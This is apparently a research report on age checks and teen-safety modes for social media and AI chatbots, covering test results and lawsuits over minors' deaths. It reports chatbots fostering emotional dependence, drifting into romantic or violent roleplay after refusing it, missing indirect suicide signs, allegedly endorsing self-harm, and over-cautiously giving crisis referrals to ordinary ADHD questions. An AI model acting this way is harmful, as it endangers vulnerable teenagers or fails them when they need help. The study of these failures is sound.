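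eSafety's comparison may understate the law's effect, because the children were a few months older at the second survey and older children are more likely to have accounts. A study described in University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) also followed teenagers too old for the ban. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds and rose by 9% among those over 16, according to Central FM. If use would also have risen among 14- and 15-year-olds without the law, its effect on them was larger than the fall of nine points. But about 86% of under-16s in the study still had access, and BMJ Group, its publisher, saw little evidence of any immediate reduction in use.

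eSafety found that awareness fell only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Some parents may have assumed that the law had ended their child's use, and a safe default in a chatbot can create the same false reassurance. Children may also have become more secretive. eSafety cannot tell from its survey how much each explanation contributed.

How well the checks worked also depended on how platforms ran them. The regulator eSafety objected in its March compliance update, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), that some platforms had encouraged users who had already given an age under 16 to try an age check. Some also let children repeat the same check until it put them at 16 or over. If a check wrongly passes 10% of minors on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, 41% will pass within five attempts (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). The true figure would be lower because some faces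 consistently look young, but limiting attempts would still be an easy improvement.

The survey does not establish that any platform broke the law. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* explains that the regulator must prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, which requires more than showing that some children still have accounts. In October 2026, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the government planned to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube.

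### Britain and Roblox

Britain's Online Safety Act has required pornography sites to check users' ages since 25 July 2025. Users can avoid the check with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. According to Ofcom, daily use of VPN apps in Britain more than doubled after the checks began, to a peak of over 1.4 million people in mid-August, and then fell to about 900,000 by November. Ofcom also reported that visits to pornography sites fell by nearly a third in the first three months.

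Neither figure separates children from adults. Many of the new VPN users may have been adults who did not want to show a website their face or ID, and some of the missing visits may have been made through VPNs, which hide the visitor's country. The figures show that the checks changed behaviour, but they are poor evidence of how much less pornography children saw. Measuring that would take repeated surveys of children, like Australia's.

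In January 2026, Roblox, a gaming platform with many users under 13, began requiring age checks for chat worldwide. Users have their age estimated from their face or show an ID, and Roblox then limits whom they can chat with by age group. Roblox told shareholders that 45% of its daily users had completed a check by the end of that month. The other 55% could still play but could not chat. The protection therefore applies to users who do nothing, whereas half the Australian children who still had accounts kept them because nobody had asked them to verify their age.

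This design makes a wrong result more harmful, because a child who passes as an adult can be placed in chats with adults. Roblox acknowledged that some parents had completed the check for their children, which put the children in the 21-and-over group. This removed more protection than a false birth date would have in a system that kept looking for signs of age.

### Character.AI and ChatGPT

Character.AI cut under-18s' daily chat time over about four weeks before closing open-ended chat to them in November 2025. Little is known about where these users went, and neither Character.AI nor its competitors appear to have published figures on this.

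Even in Character.AI's own records, a fall in under-18 chats would not prove that as many teenagers had stopped, because a teenager who opens a new account with a false age is counted as an adult. The company would have to estimate how many of its new "adults" behaved like the minors who had just left.

Koh (2026) predicts in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*, a Straits Times analysis, that without consistent checks users will move to the chatbots with the fewest restrictions. Australia's experience gives this some support. Over three months, the share of children using two platforms that eSafety had not listed as restricted rose from 16.6% to 21.8% for Pinterest and from 0.2% to 2.2% for BeReal. However, the children did not report using AI chatbots significantly more often. Most of them could still use their old platforms, so they had little need for a replacement. A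 teenager who has lost access to a favourite chatbot character may look much harder for a replacement.

In early 2026, ChatGPT's age prediction placed some adults in the restricted version meant for teenagers. TechRadar reported that they included longtime paying subscribers. Affected adults could appeal through their account settings by proving their age to Persona, an identity-verification company, but one user threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

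An adult mistaken for a minor can keep using ChatGPT without appealing, though with more restrictions. An adult wrongly shut out of Character.AI's open-ended chat loses the main thing the service offers. The same error rate therefore does more harm under exclusion than under a teen mode. Exclusion also gives minors more reason to evade the check.

### Ways around a check

eSafety asked the 357 children who still had an account after three months how they had kept it. They could give more than one reason.

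| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| Their account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another method, such as someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them get around the restriction | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing the old one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% |

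The methods that take the most effort were among the least common. eSafety suggests that children seldom needed them, so more children could use them if platforms closed the easier routes. A service that starts asking everyone for proof should not expect to remove half of its underage users, because some of the users it had never asked before would then try to get around the check.

A false birth date is the simplest method, though it fails if age prediction later overrides the date or the service demands proof.

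A minor who uses another person's face or ID to pass an age check needs that person's help or carelessness. Comparing a live selfie with the ID photo makes a borrowed ID less useful, but it cannot stop a parent or older sibling from completing the check and handing back the phone. Repeating the check at intervals would catch some of these minors, but every honest adult would also have to keep proving their age.

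Some chatbots can also be used without an account. Internet Matters' *ChatGPT parental controls*, a guide from a British online safety charity, warns parents that a child who uses ChatGPT without logging in avoids any controls they have set. Gemini can also be used without a Google account, Koh notes, while Anthropic requires every Claude user to register and disables accounts that it judges to belong to under-18s. Compulsory registration stops children from avoiding controls this way, but it also ends anonymous use for adults. A company could instead give the under-18 version to everyone who is not logged in, which would protect children without requiring adults to identify themselves.

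A user can get around the protections on an old account, including a link to a parent, by opening a new one. The new account also lacks the history that age prediction depends on. A service could apply the under-18 version to each new account until it had enough evidence that the owner was an adult, but this would restrict every new adult customer for a while.

No single company can stop a teenager from moving to another service. Koh therefore argues for making age checks mandatory across chatbots. A mandate would leave fewer services without checks, but it would have less effect on services based abroad or on models that people run on their own computers. If companies restrict only what is harmful, teenagers can still get help with homework and ordinary questions, and so have less reason to leave.

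### Privacy and free expression

Age checks that collect identity documents create a target for thieves. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that an attacker had gained access to a system used by an outside customer service provider, possibly exposing photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The provider had used the photographs to review age-related appeals, so many of the affected users had sent their IDs to dispute an earlier decision about their age.

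ChatGPT's design has a similar weakness, because it asks for documents mainly from people whose age it may have misjudged. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a billion users, age prediction wrongly restricted 45 million adults. If one in ten appealed with an ID, the company checking the IDs would handle 4.5 million documents.

The usual safeguard against theft is to delete the documents at once. According to TechRadar, OpenAI says that it never sees the ID or image, that Persona tells it only whether the user is an adult, and that the data is deleted after verification. Prompt deletion greatly limits what a thief can take. A company that checks 10,000 documents a day holds about 10,000 at any time if it keeps each for one day, and about 3.65 million if it keeps each for a year. But users cannot check whether a company has deleted their documents, and disputed cases that need a human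 reviewer take longer to resolve.

Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation in the United States and the Open Rights Group in Britain, have objections to age checks that better security would not remove, including the loss of anonymity. People ask chatbots about sexuality, addiction, debts and violent partners, and some will not ask if they think someone could connect the question to their name. Many adults have already given up complete anonymity by sharing their email address or card number with a chatbot, so a check often adds to what the company could find out about them. The loss is greatest for people who now use a chatbot without logging in.

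Cryptographic proofs address much of this objection because they confirm an age band without revealing a name. A well-designed system also keeps the issuer from learning where the user presents the proof. However, the proof protects the user's identity only during the age check. Someone still has to establish the user's age first, and the chatbot's operator can still connect conversations to an account through other details.

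It also does little for people without documents or a suitable phone, such as some migrants, homeless people and older adults. Services can offer facial estimation as an alternative, but a 19-year-old with a young face and no ID may fail every test. Civil liberties groups consider it unjust to make access to lawful speech depend on documents that some adults lack. Placing the 19-year-old in a teen mode does less harm than excluding them, because they keep most of the service.

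Age checks can also limit speech by deterring adults from lawful material and by cutting minors off from discussion and information. In November 2026 a lawyer for the Australian government defended the minimum age against a challenge by Reddit in the country's highest court, arguing that it was a modest and justified curb on political expression, according to The Straits Times. A chatbot filter aimed at romantic roleplay is easier to defend as modest and justified than one that also blocks questions about contraception or politics.

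Koh reports that Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, would make youth safety filters the default for everyone. If users can turn the filter off without proving their age, nobody has to show a face or a document, which largely removes the objections about anonymity and about people who lack identity documents. The objection about speech also becomes weaker because any adult can remove the filter, although any teenager can too.

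If adults had to prove their age to turn the filter off, they would again have to submit documents. In the billion-user example, age prediction wrongly restricts 5% of adults, so if more than 5% wanted the filter off, more adults would be asked for proof than under age prediction. A universal default that only proof of age can remove therefore protects adults' privacy only if the filter is mild enough that very few of them want to remove it.

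## Whether protective modes change what chatbots say

Even a perfect age check protects teenagers only if the teen version of the chatbot behaves differently. In tests, telling a chatbot that its user was a teenager greatly reduced romantic roleplay and encouragement of emotional dependence, but did much less to improve how well it detected that the teenager was in danger.

### How testers simulate a teenager

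Testers open an account with a teenager's age, or instruct a language model to treat the user as a teenager, and then send messages that a teenager might write. They score each reply against criteria such as whether it names a crisis hotline. In Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the testers play characters who range from curious to vulnerable to provocative. The testers often repeat a prompt because a chatbot's reply can vary. In larger academic studies, one language model plays the teenager and another scores the replies.

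Testers control both the messages and the settings, so they can compare a chatbot's behaviour with a protection on and off. Their results are therefore the best available evidence of how well protections work in simulated harmful exchanges.

The tests cannot show how often real teenagers get a bad reply. If a chatbot mishandles a quarter of the crisis prompts in a test, that rate does not apply to all its conversations with teenagers, who also ask about things like homework and football.

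The tests also do not measure harm itself. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) classifies what child-safety benchmarks score. One of them, KORA, has an emotional attachment category that covers whether the chatbot encourages a child to form a bond, not whether any child has formed one.

### ChatGPT before and after the launch

Common Sense Media's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens is the most detailed test of a chatbot's teen mode. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts from accounts registered to 13- to 17-year-olds, using the default settings. They sent about half of the prompts before the launch, between 13 July and 17 August 2026, and the rest between 25 August and 28 September.

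Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers sent these prompts from 13-year-olds' accounts with a linked parent, and Common Sense Media compared the replies from the two periods.

| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
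| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts out of 201, which could easily be chance. The drop in hotlines is less likely to be chance, but it varied greatly by topic.

| Topic of the prompt | Named a hotline before | Named a hotline after |
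|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

ChatGPT also asked questions much less often after the launch. Before it, almost every reply to the 201 prompts contained at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, 13% of replies did. Clinicians ask such questions because the answer can reveal that a worrying message is an emergency. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* describes a similar weakness in two chatbots, which both gave simulated teenagers lists of advice about eating and weight without asking for more information.

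Replies became about half as long, but their average reading level on matched prompts rose from about eighth grade to tenth, so a 13-year-old could find the shorter replies harder to follow.

However, clinical reviewers judged the content of many later crisis replies to be sound, and some were better than before. ChatGPT refused to help a 13-year-old hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother, recognised her physical symptoms as dangerous and repeatedly told her to see a paediatrician. It generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in either period.

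Common Sense Media still rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s, largely because of missed referrals. The organization expects a chatbot to respond adequately to at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, and ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania. ChatGPT would have received a much better rating if it had been judged only on whether it gave dangerous instructions.

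The comparison does not show that the teen mode caused the decline, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September. The testers could have separated the two effects by sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods. If replies to those accounts had also named fewer hotlines in September, a change to the model would be the more likely cause.

The accounts in the earlier period also belonged to teenagers, who already had some protections. The results therefore measure the change around the launch, not the full difference between the teen and adult versions of ChatGPT.

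The assessment has other limits. Common Sense Media did not calculate how well its scorers agreed with one another. It tested only in the United States and left out voice mode, image generation and group chats.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, the part of Common Sense Media that ran the tests, has a possible conflict of interest because it takes money from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial independence. OpenAI is one of Common Sense Media's funders, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That money would give testers a reason to be lenient, so it does not explain the harsh rating.

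OpenAI disputes the results. It told Axios that, in its own, larger-scale data, ChatGPT displayed more hotline resources to under-18s during the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). But that number could rise because more teenagers used ChatGPT, because more of them were in crisis, or because ChatGPT offered hotlines where nobody needed them. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to publish the share of crisis conversations in which ChatGPT named a hotline.

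### Roleplay and friendship

Protection against sexual content was the most reliable part of the teen mode. ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual roleplay after the launch, but it had also done so in July, before the launch, so the refusals can't be attributed to the launch.

The refusals depended partly on wording. ChatGPT turned down "I want to kiss you", but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as if it were the tester's partner. It also said it would not play out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, then began narrating it in the next sentence. OpenAI's rules for under-18s prohibit first-person violent roleplay even when it is not graphic.

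Friendship with the chatbot was a bigger weakness. Testers sent 168 prompts about feelings, relationships and growing up from a 13-year-old's account and a 17-year-old's account, before and after the launch. Most replies were functionally identical. In both periods, when a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when the danger came from another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely when the concern was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT itself.

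OpenAI had updated its rules to discourage this kind of friendship, but the replies hardly changed. A parent who checked the settings would have seen that the teen mode was on, but not that this part of it was having little effect.

Testers also found no meaningful difference between the replies to 13-year-olds and those to 17-year-olds. A single teen mode may therefore be too permissive for the youngest users, too strict for the oldest, or both.

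### Parental alerts

Testers set up more than a dozen newly linked accounts to find out what triggers an alert, but none produced one. The testers posed as four teenagers: one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. Their conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), OpenAI checks the parent's identity when the parent asks to link the accounts, to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. This check can take several hours. For linked accounts, the company has committed to sending alerts within an hour.

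Common Sense Media learned of the roughly three-hour delay only when OpenAI reviewed a draft of the assessment. It then found that some test accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who leads the Institute, told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that several accounts past the activation period still produced no alerts.

Common Sense Media does not say how many accounts were past the delay, so it is unclear how much this proves. If there were four, a system that alerted parents in half of all such conversations would still have a 6% chance of sending no alerts (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). With 13 accounts, the chance would be about one in 8,000. Four accounts without alerts would be a bad sign, but they could not show whether alerts fail nearly always or about half the time.

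OpenAI announced alerts for eating disorders on 18 August but did not launch them until 10 September. Testers posed as teenagers with eating disorders on half the accounts, and any tests they ran on those accounts before 10 September could not have triggered that kind of alert.

Testers did receive four alerts during their main mental health tests, which lasted weeks:

| Period | Prompts sent from the account | Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | Alerts | Delay |
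|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| After launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

A parent needs one timely warning about a crisis, so the system did not need to send hundreds of alerts. But neither of the later alerts showed when the conversation had taken place, and the system did not repeat either one when the testers continued to discuss suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

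Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, because only accounts with weeks of such history produced alerts. The linking delay would produce much the same pattern, since older accounts have had time to finish linking. Only the new accounts that were past the delay can help show which explanation is right. If Common Sense Media is right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months of homework and then mentions suicide for the first time may be no better protected than one with a new account.

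Even if the delay explains every missed alert, it still matters to families, because a parent who links accounts after a frightening evening may get no warnings that night. OpenAI's help page did not mention the delay until after the tests.

Alerts can also put a teenager at risk. The suicidal character in the tests was a 14-year-old whose mother was dead and whose father was abusive. She told ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him. The testers counted it as a failure that no alert was sent, but alerting her father could have endangered her. A safer system would need to contact someone else for a teenager like her.

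Parental alerts protect few teenagers when few families opt in, and even fewer when the system misses crises. If 2% of teenagers had a linked parent, as in the earlier model, and the system caught half of their crises, parents would be alerted to 1% of all teenagers' crises.

### Limits that a teenager can undo

After testers deleted the study mode prefix during a parent's scheduled Study Hours, ChatGPT completed every assignment. OpenAI told Axios that it left this exit intentionally, choosing a flexible tool over a hard lock after consulting education experts and teenagers. A parent who expects Study Hours to prevent cheating would therefore be mistaken.

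Homework reminders had even less effect. With study mode off, testers asked ChatGPT to complete 80 assignments. A reminder to try study mode appeared 91% of the time, but ChatGPT completed every assignment. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of them. Like TikTok's time prompt, the reminder was on by default and easy to ignore.

In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, testers saw only two break reminders from ChatGPT, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of nearly 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminder appears to depend on the length of a single chat, so a teenager who keeps opening new ones might never see it.

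Quiet Hours was harder to bypass, and the only workaround testers found was changing the time zone. Common Sense Media recommends basing the schedule on the parent's settings instead of the device's clock, which would prevent this workaround without restricting anyone else.

### Teenagers with adult accounts

The accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched to the teen mode, although testers opened more than 160 chats on them during and after school hours.

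OpenAI says age prediction can take up to two weeks, but the test lasted only seven days. It also says users get some added content protections while their age is being assessed, though weaker ones than in the teen mode. Common Sense Media saw no visible change in safeguards. A test of three or four weeks would show whether the system eventually moves these accounts to the teen mode. Even if it does, a teenager may spend two weeks without the full protections.

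ChatGPT adapted some replies after testers said they were 13. This may help, but Common Sense Media warns that parents could take it as a sign that teen mode is on.

Research on younger children suggests that such clues give only part of the benefit. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested 13 language models with questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Each question came with no sign of the user's age, with wording that implied a child, or with an instruction that gave the child's age range. On a scale from 1 to 5, the wording that implied a child raised the average score by 0.89 points, and the explicit instruction raised it by 1.67. If teenagers' clues work similarly, a minor who talks about school but isn't identified as a minor may get about half the improvement of one who is.

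### The same conversation with and without a teen prompt

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with and without protective instructions, which the ChatGPT assessment did not do. It tested 18 chatbot configurations through developer APIs rather than consumer apps. Each configuration ran the same scenarios twice, once with no added instructions and once with a prompt saying that the user was 13 to 17. The prompt also told the chatbot to put safety first, avoid romantic roleplay and emotional dependence, and encourage support from trusted people.

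Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios and helped develop 22 safety criteria. A language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges each, and another model scored the conversations. The last column below shows the proportion of failures that the prompt removed.

| Type of failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a romantic or sexual relationship | 26% | 5% | 81% |
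| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% | 72% |
| Helping with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% | 61% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% | None |
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% | 42% |

The overall reduction of 42% is close to the 40% effectiveness of the weaker protection in the model of harmful exchanges, but the variation behind that average matters more. The prompt worked well when it told the chatbot to avoid a particular behaviour, but did not work when the chatbot first had to recognise an unstated danger. Failures to respond properly to recent self-harm also stayed close to 75%.

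Replies sometimes stopped failing without becoming good. On emotional dependence, many moved from "fail" to "partly met", but the share that fully met the criterion rose only from 4% to 18%.

Choosing a better model could matter more than adding the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the time without the prompt, while Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 43.6% of the time with it. So a teenager whom an age check misses could be safer with one chatbot than a correctly identified teenager is with another. But GPT-6.1 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting, which users of a free app may not get.

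Protections also weakened under pressure. When the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal, the rate at which chatbots diagnosed a mental health condition rose by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt and 9.9 with it. The prompt helped much more when the teenager turned down outside help, which raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 points without the prompt but only 1.6 with it.

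Some of the models write out their reasoning before they reply, which gives a clue to why they fail. When the reasoning did not identify a risk, 66% of the replies failed. When it identified the risk but the plan left out something the situation required, 58% failed, compared with 14% when the plan was complete. Models that skipped a step usually gave the teenager's refusal as the reason. ChatGPT for Teens behaved similarly when a tester described signs of psychosis, then claimed to be joking and asked it to forget them. It removed the disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended speaking to an adult.

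The failure rates do not estimate how often chatbots fail real teenagers. Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario, which raises the rates. No teenagers checked whether the simulated messages sounded real, although clinicians found most of those they reviewed realistic. The scoring model matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of judgements, but most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied at all. Agreement on the quality of replies was only moderate. These weaknesses affect both versions of each conversation, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either rate alone.

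Companies keep many of their teen prompts secret, so Mock and colleagues based their own largely on OpenAI's published principles for under-18s. Consumer apps may also add filters that the tests bypassed, so the apps could perform better than the models did in the tests.

### Why chatbots miss quieter risks

Chatbots may be reacting to alarming words more than to the user's age. Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (*Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, 2026) told six language models that the user was a teenager, then sent them 43 requests about sex, alcohol or other substances and 75 ordinary requests for films or television series. One of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, gave no unsuitable replies to the requests about sex and substances, but 80% of its replies to the film and television requests were unsuitable, often because it recommended titles with adult ratings.

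When Misra and colleagues changed a request for a "good" film to one for an "explicit" film, five of the six models gave fewer unsuitable replies, mainly because they refused more often. The sixth, Gemini 3 Flash, gave many more. The teenager's age was the same in both versions, so a model that properly took age into account would not have needed the word "explicit" to avoid unsuitable replies.

An adult-rated film is much less serious than a missed suicide risk, and may not be a problem for a 17-year-old. But the same weakness could explain both. A teenager who gives away a favourite possession and says goodbye to friends may never use a word that triggers a safeguard.

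Other benchmarks find that models use information about a user's age inconsistently. In *LUCid* (2026), a Gemini model that had information showing a user was a teenager refused some of the user's requests about alcohol and complied with others. *CAREBench* (2026), which focuses on risks that arise before a conversation reaches openly prohibited content, found significant gaps in every leading model it tested.

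A stricter teen filter will not catch indirect signs of danger if it looks for the same alarming words. Recognizing these signs better would require improving the model itself or using a system that follows the whole conversation. Companies could give that improvement to everyone, including adults in crisis and minors they had not identified as minors.

### Companion and general chatbots

The few tests that compare companion chatbots with other kinds suggest that companions are riskier for teenagers. Clark's 2025 study, *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, presented 10 chatbots with six harmful proposals from fictional teenagers. The two companions endorsed the proposals in 7 of 12 cases (58%), while the eight bots that acted as therapists did so in 12 of 48 (25%). Two companions are too few to represent companion chatbots generally. All 10 bots responded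 immediately to explicit mentions of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity". Mock and colleagues found the same failure with indirect language a year later.

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* covers 15 companion and 10 general chatbots. All the general chatbots had a policy on self-harm content, compared with seven of the companions (47%). About a third of the companions and 40% of the general chatbots had any age-verification procedure. A company without a self-harm policy is less likely to have tested for unsafe replies on the subject, though having a policy does not guarantee safe ones.

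In another investigation, described by Mock and colleagues, adult researchers from the campaign group ParentsTogether Action used Character.AI accounts with registered ages of 12 to 15. Characters offered a marijuana edible to a user registered as 15 and encouraged users to hide relationships from their parents. The accounts already had a child's age on record, so an age check would not have prevented these replies.

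General chatbots have failed badly too. In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm to test a chatbot. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that the chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time, including dangerous information about suicide. ChatGPT generally withheld such information in Common Sense Media's 2026 tests. The two groups used different prompts and scoring, so comparing their results does not show how much chatbots improved. But the review also reports that newer chatbots respond much better to explicit disclosures than older ones did.

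### Unneeded referrals and refusals

A chatbot can also be too cautious. ChatGPT for Teens offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD (90%), although the experts judged that none of these prompts warranted one. It did so for only 74% of the prompts that did warrant one. Teenagers who repeatedly see crisis resources after asking about concentration may start to ignore them, even when they need help.

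Mentioning a trusted adult can also be a mistake. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 replies to children whose parent or relative might have been harming them. About a quarter recommended talking to a parent or family member without qualification, and only 31% explicitly suggested someone outside the situation. ChatGPT's rise from 87% to 94% in mentioning trusted adults is an improvement only when the adult is safe.

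*CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that refusals create conversational dead ends, and proposes rewriting unsafe replies and bare refusals as guidance suited to a teenager. In tests by Arif and colleagues, 84% of the replies about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. Such replies avoid giving dangerous information but do little for a child who has asked for help.

Some young users say that losing access altogether hurt them. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of companion users' first-person accounts, one minor wrote that an app had helped with their mental health until an age restriction shut them out. Another user described the opposite problem, in which a character continued sexual roleplay after the user said they were underage. If a company responded to that complaint by excluding all minors, more young users would lose access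 to apps they find helpful.

Benchmarks that reward caution can encourage too much of it. *MinorBench* (2025) measures how often models refuse requests that are unsuitable for children. Without child-safety instructions, most of the six models refused fewer than 10% of these requests, and strict instructions raised the rate sharply for nearly all of them. But on this measure, a model that only refused to answer a question about self-harm would score as well as one that refused and told the child where to get help.

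## Cases of harm involving minors

Tests with simulated teenagers cannot show what happens to real teenagers when a chatbot fails them. The most detailed accounts of real cases come from lawsuits. In most of the best-known cases, recognising the user as a minor would have changed little by itself, because the service had no separate version for minors or its operator already had good reason to know that the user was one.

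No court has ruled that a chatbot caused a minor's death or injury. The families' accounts of the conversations remain allegations, and the companies dispute many of them. Suicide rarely has a single cause. In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour.

| Child and service | Age on the account | Automatic protections | Opt-in protections in the product | What the parents knew |
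|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III, 14, Character.AI | No court finding | General content rules | None | That he was withdrawing, but not about the chats |
| Juliana Peralta, 13, Character.AI | No court finding | General content rules | None | Not that she used it |
| Texas boy, 15 when he began, Character.AI | No court finding | General content rules | None | Nothing until they found the chats on his phone |
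| Texas girl, 9 when she began, Character.AI | Presumably false, since the minimum age was 13 | General content rules | None | Nothing for almost two years |
| Adam Raine, 16, ChatGPT | No court finding | Refusals and crisis referrals for all users | None | Not that he discussed suicide with it |
| Mathias Habib, 15, ChatGPT | Not stated by the family's lawyers | At least those for all users | Not stated | Not stated |
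| "Emma", 13, Gemini in Google Search | A school account | Hotline information, according to Google | None that her parents knew of | Not that she had access |

### Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, blamed his extensive and intimate conversations with Character.AI's characters (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). According to Garcia's complaint, the characters took part in sexual roleplay with him and did not get him help when he wrote about suicide. His parents had noticed that he was withdrawing, and had restricted his phone and arranged therapy. They were already doing more than most parental controls require of a parent, but the app had no protective setting for them to turn on.

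Character.AI expressed sorrow over his death and announced more protections for minors on the day Garcia's suit became public, but it denied liability in court. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of legal slides, reproduces its main arguments. The company compared the case to failed lawsuits over songs, films and video games, and said that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred this one too. It also argued that product liability law does not cover a service or intangible ideas.

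Juliana Peralta died by suicide in Colorado in November 2023, about three months before Sewell, and her parents sued in September 2025. They allege that she repeatedly told a character she was thinking about suicide. The character sometimes answered with sympathy and urged her not to think that way. According to her parents, it never gave her a crisis line or told anyone. Character.AI replied that it takes users' safety very seriously. Common Sense Media's testers would have scored the sympathetic replies as missed referrals.

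The two children in the Texas suit against Character.AI, filed in December 2024, survived. The mother of one, an autistic boy, alleges that a character spoke approvingly to him about self-harm. When he complained about his parents' limits on screen time, she says, another character expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. The limits were a kind of opt-in protection set outside the app, and the chatbot allegedly turned him against the parents who enforced them. The family of the other child, a girl, alleges that she was exposed to sexualised content on the app from the age of nine. The company would not discuss the suit, but said it had a model for teenagers that made such content less likely. It introduced that model after most of the events in the complaint.

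### ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a Californian, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, according to Tyson & Mendes, an American law firm. His parents allege that ChatGPT cut him off emotionally from his family and encouraged him to harm himself. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, Fortune (2025) reports. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

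OpenAI denies responsibility. In its formal answer of November 2025, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk for years before using it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms by getting around the chatbot's safeguards. It also cited a rule that under-18s needed a parent's consent to use ChatGPT, though the service did not verify it.

A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between, so the number of referrals does not settle the dispute. When the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Those safeguards applied to all users by default, and the family's case is largely that they weakened over time.

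Mathias Habib, who lived in Lebanon, was 15 when he died by suicide. His family sued OpenAI in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, alleges that ChatGPT drew him without prompting into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that, by his father's count, "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three chat sessions.

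Neither word would appear on a list of warning signs. If the allegations are accurate, ChatGPT missed indirect signs from a real teenager, similar to those that chatbots missed from simulated teenagers in Mock and colleagues' tests. Mathias's lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause. But investigators often cannot explain a suicide, so the lack of another known cause is weak evidence that ChatGPT was responsible.

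### Gemini on a school computer

"Emma", a 13-year-old from North Carolina, survived. Her parents sued Google in November 2026 over AI Mode, a Google Search feature that lets people converse with Gemini. According to *Emma v. Google* (2026), published by her lawyers at EdTech Law Center, Emma never looked for a chatbot, and AI Mode appeared on her school-issued laptop in response to an ordinary search. By March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it.

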